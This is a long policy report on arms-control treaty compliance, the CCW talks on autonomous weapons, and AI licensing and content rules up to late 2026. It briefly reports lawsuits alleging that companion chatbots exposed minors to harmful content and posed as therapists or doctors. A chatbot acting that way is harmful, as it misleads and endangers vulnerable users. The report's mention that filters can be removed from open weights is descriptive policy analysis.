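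Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still unresolved at the end of June. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete everything the council had demanded before its rights could be restored. The members relaxed this condition in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the council restore the rights on the basis of progress. This seems reasonable, because the new government was helping to uncover the weapons and had not used them. It would be a poor precedent for a government that had only promised to cooperate.

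The remaining work needs money as well as access. Abdulghany cites an OPCW estimate of about €12.3 million in extra costs for 2027, and Koblentz warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

In the Chinese breach, private companies were breaking national law, and their government could shut them down once outsiders had shown roughly where to look. In the Syrian breach, the government itself was the offender, so even with better evidence, nobody inside the country was willing and able to act on it. Under an agreement on AI, a company could hide a training run from its own government, or a government could hide one from other states.

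### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Soldiers under attack can't tell at once whether a gas is lethal, so their side might respond with something worse. Tear gas also drives soldiers out of trenches, where bullets and shells can kill them.

Ukraine accuses Russia of using CS, a common tear gas, at the front, and has asked the OPCW for help. OPCW teams collected samples from the Ukrainian authorities, checked the records of who had handled them, and sent the samples to designated laboratories. The laboratories found CS in samples from all three OPCW visits.

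| OPCW report | Incidents | Where laboratories found CS |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One, in September 2024 | A grenade and soil from a trench |
| February 2025 | Three, in October 2024 | Grenades, soil and vegetation |
| June 2025 | One, on 28 February 2025 | Two grenade shells, soil, vegetation and the remains of a drone |

In the first case, two laboratories working separately got the same result, according to OPCW (2024). The OPCW had no mandate to decide who had used the gas, and its first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical (The Moscow Times, *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples*, 2024). Russia denies the accusation and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

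Other governments went further. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions on Russian government bodies and companies. Dutch and German officials reported in 2025 that Russia's use of such chemicals was increasing, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. All three governments support Ukraine in the war, and their findings rest partly on unpublished intelligence.

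The OPCW team that identified attackers in Syria has no authority in Ukraine, but the 2018 decision that created it also allows the organisation to advise a country that investigates an attack on its own territory. Ukraine used this provision and in November 2026 published a 79-page report that blamed Russian troops for an attack in 2024. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Proper handling shows that nobody tampered with a sample after Ukraine collected it, but not who threw the grenade, which is the point Russia disputes.

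Morrow suggested that states largely complied with the ban on gas because only commanders could supply it. A tear-gas grenade, however, is small and cheap, and police forces everywhere stock them, so a single unit might use one without orders. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 cases of alleged use, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026). If that figure is even roughly right, commanders must at least have tolerated the practice. The OPCW has tested samples from only five incidents.

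By December 2026 the OPCW's members had not suspended any of Russia's rights. Russia had lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023, when too few members voted to re-elect it. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop using tear gas, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

### Leaving the landmine and cluster munitions treaties

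Syria broke a treaty while remaining a member, whereas several European governments gave notice and left. Their countries all border Russia or its ally Belarus. Russia has never joined the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and it has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine.

A cluster munition is a shell or bomb that scatters many small bomblets. Some fail to explode and can kill people years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans their use, production, transfer and possession. Lithuania became the first state to leave the convention, although it had no cluster munitions at the time. Its government argued that the country should not deny itself a weapon that its likely enemy was free to use.

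In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that the military threat had grown sharply and that their armies needed more freedom in how they defended the border. Finland, which shares a land border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, announced a similar plan two weeks later.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
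|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Both treaties require six months' notice, and a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. This stops a government from leaving during a war, when the rule matters most, but it also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, though the state must explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice. No state has left the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol.

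The military case for mines rests largely on Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, when dense Russian minefields badly slowed the attackers. Many of those mines were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, but anti-personnel mines made them harder to clear. The Red Cross and campaigners reply that anti-personnel mines add little to modern defences and that civilians will live with them long after any war. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay in the treaty, so bordering Russia doesn't fully explain a country's choice, though Norway's border is short and remote.

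The 1997 mine ban treaty had a lasting effect even on some of the states that left. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, and would have to make or buy new ones. The states that left also followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, which gave other governments six months' warning. But they left because of a threat from outside the treaty, which the remaining members could do nothing about. Campaigners had obtained a strong ban by going ahead without the great powers, and members next to one of those powers later found it hardest to keep.

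Ukraine could not leave in this way because it was already at war. It was still a member when the United States announced in November 2024 that it would supply anti-personnel mines, so Ukraine broke the treaty by accepting them. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could then send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026.

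### Do treaties work in general?

A handful of breaches and withdrawals can't show how well treaties usually work. Steven Hoffman, a Canadian specialist in global health law, and his colleagues tried to measure this across all fields in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman recounts that they searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had quantified a treaty's effect, then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

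In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects that governments intended. They found no such pattern for treaties on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, shipping or security. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slower legal processes. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms appeared able to make treaties in the weaker fields more effective, so Poirier and Hoffman recommend that governments consider adding them.

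An average over a whole field can hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol. Studies of this kind often compare members with non-members, which is difficult when every state has joined the treaty.

Critics can also object that the hardest problems get the weakest treaties, because governments accept penalties only when they expect to comply easily. Suppose that, without a treaty, an easy problem would improve by 20 per cent and a hard one would worsen by 20 per cent. Governments attach penalties only to the treaty on the easy problem, and each treaty improves the outcome by 5 percentage points. The easy problem then improves by 25 per cent and the hard one worsens by 15 per cent. A researcher who compared only these outcomes might credit the 40-point gap to the penalties, although both treaties helped equally.

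Good studies reduce this error by comparing similar countries, or the same country before and after it joins a treaty. They can't remove it when comparing treaties with and without enforcement, because governments don't choose at random which treaties include penalties. This makes the finding on enforcement less certain, but it also weakens the conclusion that treaties without penalties are useless. Some of them may have kept a hard problem from getting worse.

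The word "enforcement" also covers very different measures. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan for the research, gives examples ranging from legal penalties and fines to public shaming. China's foam industry largely gave up CFC-11 after little more than exposure and national inspections. Assad's government kept chemical weapons until it fell, despite exposure, missile strikes and the loss of its vote.

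## Applying the law of armed conflict to autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Armies must obey the law of armed conflict whatever technology they use, so it already covers military AI, although states wrote it with human soldiers in mind. It is hardest to apply to autonomous weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts that meets in Geneva, describes these weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A drone that circles over an area and dives on whatever its software takes for an enemy radar fits this description, even though a person launched it, but a drone that a pilot steers by video does not. According to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts,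 but armies have not introduced them widely.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Three rules govern most attacks. States wrote them into a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The rules also bind states that have not joined the protocol, because they are customary law, meaning practice that states accept as obligatory.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may target only fighters and military objectives, and must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. An attacker also may not target soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A tank or a warship is a military objective by its nature, and software can learn to recognise one. Other objects become lawful targets only because of where they are or how an army uses them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and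 returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon that struck the bus then could be attacking civilians even though it had identified the bus correctly.

Even accurate software can make many such mistakes where civilians greatly outnumber targets. Suppose an area contains 1,000 trucks, ten of which carry rocket launchers. The software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian trucks for launchers. On average it would pick out 9.5 launchers and 9.9 civilian trucks, so more than half of its attacks would hit civilians. In a desert with ten launchers and ten civilian trucks, the same software would hit a civilian truck in about one attack in a hundred. Whether a weapon can comply with the law therefore depends heavily on where an army uses it.

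The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software might estimate how many people are near a target, but the value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on the commander's plans and may vanish once the enemy has crossed it. The law also gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon must therefore make this judgement in advance, for every target the weapon might choose. The commander may be able to do this for a weapon that searches a few empty fields for half an hour, but hardly for one that searches a province for a week.

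Under the rule of precaution, attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military and to reduce harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. If a weapon has no radio link to its operator, only its software can call off the attack. Bruun points out that states agree the rule applies but do not agree on what "feasible" precautions require from the users of autonomous weapons. An army whose enemy jams its radios could argue that keeping a link is not feasible. Its critics could reply that it should then keep the weapon away from towns.

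### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the circling drone mistakes a family's car for a radar vehicle. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge, though recklessness is sometimes enough. The commander expected the drone to attack radars, the programmers never foresaw the error, and nobody can put a drone on trial. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate committed one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it would be unjust to hold any of these people responsible, and that armies therefore should not use such weapons.

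One reply is that ordinary weapons leave the same gap. If a guided missile malfunctions and hits a house, it may be that no one has committed a crime, but the state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and can owe compensation. In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed extending this into a system of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody had meant to cause it. In practice, though, victims of war can rarely make a foreign state pay.

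Another reply is that a commander who sends out a system without understanding what it will attack may be reckless. Once an army knows that its drones mistake cars for radar vehicles, it cannot call the next deaths unforeseen. The gap is therefore widest for a weapon's first mistakes. But investigators can establish what the army knew only if the weapon keeps records that people can interpret. The ICRC wants states to require such records, though the army under suspicion would normally hold them.

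### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told a meeting in September 2026 that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional bans or restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons, but wants each state to choose how. It also argues that the weapons could help armies comply with the law. This is possible, because a machine feels neither fear nor anger and can wait to be shot at before it fires. But armies publish too little about how these weapons perform for outsiders to check the claim.

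Austria replied that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. States have had this problem before, when the US Army's lawyers found blinding lasers lawful seven years before governments agreed to ban them. Most states do not systematically review their new weapons. Bruun notes that earlier treaties made vague duties specific. For example, the 1996 rules on landmines require armies to mark and fence certain minefields. If the law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Russia says, states would lose little by spelling out how it applies.

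The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. This is harder to justify as a clarification of existing law, which contains no such ban. The proposed wording is close to the landmine treaty's definition of a mine as something set off by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The ICRC argues that it can hardly imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. Supporters of existing law can answer that it already forbids those attacks, and that a weapon that could reliably recognise surrender would be lawful, although no army has publicly shown that it has one.

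### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the framework convention to which states added the laser ban. In 2013 its members asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The meetings began in 2014, and in 2016 states replaced them with a formal expert group. The group's mandate requires it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus (United Nations, 2022), so any member can block the result.

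In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty or something voluntary. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and kept revising a single draft.

Most states came to favour a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and restricting all the others. They disagreed about whether they first had to define the weapons. India thought they did, because states need to know what they are regulating. Pakistan disagreed, because autonomy is a capability that armies can add to many existing weapons. Bruun sides largely with Pakistan. Past treaties have banned weapons based on their physical design, but also on what sets them off, what they do to people or where armies use them. States could likewise ban autonomous functions that leave users without enough control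 over targets.

The draft of July 2026, which the ICRC summarises, followed the two-tier approach:

- States would not use an autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.
- For other autonomous weapons, people would have to exercise judgement and control, and states would test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions.

An earlier version had also allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. That restriction would have ruled out an attack on the bus, but it was no longer in the text by July.

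The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told states that it described the weapons, set out prohibitions that follow from existing law, required human judgement and control, and included measures to reduce risk and provisions on responsibility. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. A revised draft had circulated only the day before, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN disarmament office. But Russia, China and Britain welcomed the outcome, and a stricter text might not have won their support. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the report "the floor", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

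### The review conference of November 2026

At a review conference from 16 to 21 November, the CCW's members then had to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Before the September session, more than 70 states, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures and no firm deadline.

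Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters then weakened the text to win over the two countries.

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
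| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that its head of delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

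The final decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and states will choose only after the drafting. States did not agree on any new limit on autonomous weapons.

The majority conceded so much partly because the expert group's mandate was about to expire, and the talks would have stopped without a new decision. That would have suited Russia, which was satisfied with existing law, much better than the governments that wanted a treaty, so Russia could hold out while they had to compromise. The Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits by outvoting a government that refuses every compromise, but in Geneva such a government can block changes to the law.

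Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The group moved from listing possible elements to drafting an instrument, but any state can still block the finished text, and can do so again when states decide whether to make it binding.

### Why lasers were easier to ban

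Scharre and Lamberth separate whether states want to limit a weapon from whether a limit could work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, which can come from the wounds it causes, harm to civilians or the danger of instability. Whether a limit could work depends on how clear it is, whether armies can follow it, whether others can check that they do, and how many states must cooperate. The table applies these criteria to autonomous weapons and to blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995.

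| Criterion | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, since armies could dazzle or shoot the enemy instead | High, since a drone can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link |
| Perceived horror | A specific injury that doctors could not treat | No specific injury; people object to a machine deciding whom to kill, and to its mistakes |
| Clarity | A short ban based on what the weapon is for | States still disagree about how much human control is enough |
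| Ability to comply | Easy, because no army relied on the weapon | Difficult if jamming or speed makes human control costly |
| Checking | Doctors can examine the wounded | A software change could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous |
| States needed | The few that were developing such lasers | Many, since small drones use widely available parts |

Autonomous weapons do worse than lasers on every criterion. Military value matters most in Scharre and Lamberth's account, but it does not decide the outcome alone. Gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because it forces enemy soldiers to wear masks, which make them move slowly and shoot badly, yet most armies have given it up. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but nuclear states have kept them because they are so valuable militarily. However, the criteria come from the same historical cases they explain, and there is no formula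 for weighting them.

Scharre and Lamberth think a ban on all military AI is impractical, because it would resemble a ban on industrialisation in the late 19th century. They think limits on particular uses have a better chance. They also found that complete bans on a weapon have lasted better than rules that allow it in some circumstances. For technologies that are still developing, they recommend rules based on a weapon's intended purpose, since technical details soon go out of date.

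The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people fits this advice well. Its other proposal, to let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, resembles the failed submarine rules, which permitted an attack in some circumstances and forbade it in others. But soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so the clearer rule would also require armies to give up more.

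Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has little bearing on whether it succeeds. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, while the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among governments, has restrained exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. This gives some support to the American preference for voluntary norms. But a voluntary norm also needs a clear line between what armies may and may not do, and the November decision does not draw one.

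### A treaty without the military powers

Løvold concludes that governments that want rules on AI weapons must now look outside the CCW. Campaigners did this with landmines, and later with cluster munitions, after the CCW had failed to agree on a ban. If the review conference had used the two-thirds rule of the landmine negotiations, 86 of the 128 CCW members could have launched negotiations without the others' agreement. Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though some may not be CCW members.

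The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, is another possible forum. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The vote shows that few governments openly share Russia's position, though supporting consultations does not commit a government to a treaty.

The main argument for keeping the talks in the CCW is that it includes the countries that build the weapons. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, but it also benefits from staying in the CCW, where it can block any decision. Britain, which does not share Russia's record of obstruction, also considers the convention uniquely suited to work on autonomous weapons, and says it grounds the discussions in the law of armed conflict. Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, argues that a ban can hardly count as successful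 if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it.

A treaty among willing states would probably contain clearer rules than anything Russia and the United States would accept by 2028. It could also discourage companies in member states from making the weapons, as the landmine treaty did for mines. But members would have to trust that they could defend themselves without a weapon their enemies might use, and the countries near Russia that left the landmine treaty lost that trust. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, who supports a treaty, told the New York meeting in September that states need assurance that restraint will not harm their legitimate security interests. Banning only some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest would meet that demand more easily than a complete ban, though members would still have to agree on which ones they could safely give up.

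## Licences and content rules for AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Unlike limits on weapons, rules on what companies offer a country's citizens don't require agreement between governments. Several governments have made such rules for AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, often using methods familiar from broadcast regulation. Under a full copy of the broadcast system, a company would need a licence before releasing a model. The licence would set rules for the model's output, with stricter ones for children, and a regulator would hear complaints and could withdraw the licence. A requirement to label AI-generated material would resemble the American rule that stations must say who paid for a programme.

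Broadcasting rules limit only what a station says. An AI model can also do things, such as find a flaw in a bank's software and break in. Some outputs belong to both categories. For example, instructions for making a nerve agent are only words, but they give the reader a dangerous ability. The difference matters in law because courts protect speech more strongly than conduct. It also matters technically, because a company can add a filter that stops its chatbot from discussing a subject while the model keeps the ability, and anyone who has the weights can remove the filter.

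### Registration in China

China has come closest to licensing AI services the way broadcasters are licensed. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally or for research.

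A February 2024 technical standard turned these duties into a test. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and its chatbot must answer 90 per cent of those acceptably. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of permitted ones on subjects such as Chinese history and politics. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything political.

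China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. In 2025 it reported that the first stage of a campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the leading American models. But the rules exempt research, so this record is weak evidence about what would happen if companies needed a licence to develop a model.

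### Labels in Europe and a gap in Britain

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places few limits on the opinions a chatbot may express, but it is meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark in generated text, images, sound and video, though the EU moved to give systems already on the market a few more months to comply. Businesses that publish a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording) must disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but national regulators have had only months to enforce these duties. China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

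Labelling rules work best with people who do not intend to deceive. A fraudster can run an open-weight model without labelling its output, and readers who get used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more than they would have before.

Britain put Ofcom, its broadcasting regulator, in charge of regulating online services. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The limit for most broadcasters is much lower. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and social networks. It covers a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share its output, but a standalone chatbot that does neither can fall outside it, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

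In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into the social network X over sexualised images created by its chatbot, Grok. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. The 1899 gas declaration had a similar gap, since it banned gas projectiles but not gas cylinders. The British government has since taken the power to bring more chatbots under the Act, and on 8 December it opened a seven-week consultation on how to use that power. The new duties would cover illegal content, such as child sexual abuse images and encouragement of suicide, but would include nothing like the impartiality that Ofcom requires of television news.

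Early European penalties were small compared with these limits. In 2025 Ofcom fined a website operator £50,000 for lacking proper age checks on a site that digitally undresses people in photographs. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million the same year.

### Companion chatbots in the American states

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with the user. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders that the user is talking to AI and a referral to crisis services if the user shows signs of self-harm. The state's attorney general enforces it, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *State Companion Bot Laws*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares the laws passed by three western states.

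| | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| When the rules for minors apply | The company knows the user is a minor | It knows or has reason to believe so | It knows, or the chatbot is directed at children |
| Reminder to minors that they are talking to AI | Every three hours | Every three hours | Every hour |
| Limits on keeping minors engaged | None | Rewards that prolong use | Excessive praise, discouraging breaks, encouraging isolation and others |
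| Damages if a user sues | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses | $1,000 per violation, or actual losses | No fixed sum |

California's rule gives a company a reason not to find out its users' ages, because the extra duties begin only when the company knows them. Washington's list is more ambitious but harder to apply. Nobody has defined "excessive praise", so companies could object that they lack fair notice, as broadcasters successfully did over indecency in 2012.

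All three western laws let users sue, whereas in broadcasting a single agency decided which complaints to pursue. Allowing private lawsuits removes some of the agency's discretion and so reduces the opportunity for political pressure, but these lawsuits usually begin only after somebody has been hurt.

The largest state cases so far rest mostly on general consumer protection law. In January 2026 Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion service, and its founders. The state alleges, but has yet to prove, that the company marketed the product as safe while exposing minors to sexual content and material on self-harm, and that some of its chatbots called themselves therapists or doctors (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. In October eight states sued OpenAI,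 accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026).

Character.AI's company then went bankrupt. A broadcast station's licence cannot pass to a new owner without the FCC's approval, so the agency can set conditions on the transfer, but Character.AI had no licence. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the company planned to auction its platform along with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and 42 attorneys general objected. The company had restricted minors' access to some features, but the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that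 a buyer could lift those restrictions.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The First Amendment to the American constitution protects free speech, but courts have not settled how far it protects chatbot output. The best-known ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision.

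Developers choose how a chatbot should answer, a little as an editor does, and users lose something if the government controls what they can read. The chatbot itself has no opinions that need protection. Courts find cases easier when people use AI to make their own statements. In August 2025 another federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-altered election material.

Rules that protect children have a firmer legal basis. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. That decision would help a state defend age checks for sexual chatbots, but it would do little to help defend a ban on flattery by chatbots.

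Limits on models themselves also raise the question of whether model weights are protected speech. In 2000 a federal appeal court held that computer source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights in that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections either way.

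### Wheeler's objection to licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. This would have limited what models can do. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, objected in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences, and he concluded that they had come to protect the businesses that held them. A licence keeps competitors out, which makes the holder rich, and the holder can use that wealth to gain political influence. Wheeler says broadcasters used such influence to get many of their duties weakened or abolished.

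His argument depends partly on licences being scarce. A television licence is valuable because nobody else may use the frequency, but a government could license every AI company that met its standards. Large companies would still find it easier than small ones to pay for tests and lawyers, so Altman's proposal could have protected OpenAI from some competition.

Wheeler instead wanted a new agency to set standards for the effects of all AI products. He gave the example of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that emitted a weak radio signal and therefore had to meet FCC limits. But a manufacturer must show that such a device complies before selling it, so this requirement is closer to a licence than Wheeler suggests. The main difference from a broadcasting licence is that any toy that meets the limits can qualify.

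### The federal arrangements of 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration began to decide when some models could be released, although Congress had not created Altman's agency. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing but set out a "voluntary framework" to give the government early access to the most capable models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, which it restored on 1 July.

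On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July. It reportedly finished its framework in August but has not published it.

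The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none would alone. The think tank leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June. The label fairly describes the effect, since companies have good reason to wait for approval. But broadcasters at least have a published law, a right to a hearing and an appeal, while AI companies have a secret framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that outsiders do not even know which models it covers. Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the framework, and Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains the case.

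The government justified its intervention by what the models could do, and some critics accept that justification. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it fears that an administration able to delay a model on security grounds could secretly demand changes to what the model says. It gives no example of such a demand, though a secret one would be hard to discover.

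The FCC has had only a small role in regulating AI. In 2024 it ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices, and it fined a political consultant $6 million over calls that imitated President Biden. It also proposed that broadcasters disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements, but did not adopt the rule before the administration changed. In December 2025 Trump told the agency's chairman to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, so the agency probably could not impose such a standard on AI developers.

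### How the FCC used its powers in 2025 and 2026

The FCC's treatment of broadcasters shows how officials might use a licence for AI. In July 2025 the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, which owns CBS, to Skydance. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump over the editing of a CBS interview. Skydance also promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, denied any connection between the lawsuit and the approval.

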